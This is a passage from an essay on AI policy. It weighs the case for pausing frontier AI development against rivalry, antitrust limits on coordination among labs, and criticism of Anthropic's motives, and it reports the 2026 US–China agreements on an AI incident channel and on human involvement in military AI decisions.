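A pause could be worthwhile even if the rival did overtake. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance that a rival state takes the lead from 10% to 30%. In 100 such cases, it would prevent four catastrophes and let the rival take the lead 20 more times. The pause would be worth it if the rival's lead were less than a fifth as bad as a catastrophe.

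People who expect the first superintelligence to let its owner dominate the world permanently will put the harm much higher than a fifth, while those who expect China to sell more AI products for a few years will put it far lower. The 6% also has to include accidents caused by the rival. If a pause handed the lead to a less careful developer, it might not reduce the danger. But if both sides are equally likely to lose control, it matters less who leads.

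### Cartels and incumbents

Companies that agree to slow down are also agreeing to limit what they offer customers, as a cartel does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation between laboratories could prevent a race to the bottom, but acknowledges that people inside the laboratories worry about attracting attention from competition regulators. Anthropic has asked regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they would allow.

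An agreement among AI companies to delay their models for the sake of safety might violate American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this could not justify suppressing competition. Sharing test results or methods of preventing accidents carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace, and a company that slows down alone has made no agreement. Congress could remove most of the legal problem by exempting a pacing agreement or imposing the pace itself.

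In its charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This commits OpenAI to very little in practice, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor such as Anthropic met the description.

Others object that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. A general slowdown helps the leading company because its competitors have less chance to catch up. Anthropic was behind in 2023, when Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown. He may have changed his mind for the technical reasons he gives, but the change also benefits his company.

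The best reply to Karpf is that Amodei has asked governments to make his proposals compulsory, and a regulator could set the pace without consulting him. Support from less successful developers also makes a plot by the leaders less likely. The July signers included senior people from Meta and Thinking Machines, which were behind Anthropic and OpenAI. But they signed as employees, and their companies made no commitment. Pacing could also let weaker developers continue at full speed until they caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though Amodei hasn't promised that.

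### What Trump and Xi agreed

The July signers wanted an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Talks between the American and Chinese governments are the closest thing so far, though they still fall far short of that. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The dialogue can therefore cover ordinary chatbots and drones without addressing superintelligence in the usual sense.

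In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and methods of keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

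Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

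Chinese accounts were vaguer. China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI when Washington had not yet published its own summary, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it only reports what Xi said and doesn't mention military operations.

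Trump later told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian article that cites Reuters. The two presidents did sign a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Its four points covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

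In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, since it covers conventional operations, but much less formal. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved", and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves hundreds of computer-recommended targets an hour is involved in a sense, but may have little control.

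Neither the dialogue nor the understanding restrains the development of AI, so both countries could keep every promise they have made and still train larger models as fast as they can. The understanding concerns what an army may let a finished system do. The incident channel is for use after something goes wrong, and exchanging test methods doesn't oblige either side to hold back a model that fails. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

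The talks could still make a later slowdown easier. If American and Chinese officials learn to test models the same way, they will more easily agree on which ones are dangerous. Regularly reporting accidents would also give each side some evidence of the other's honesty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
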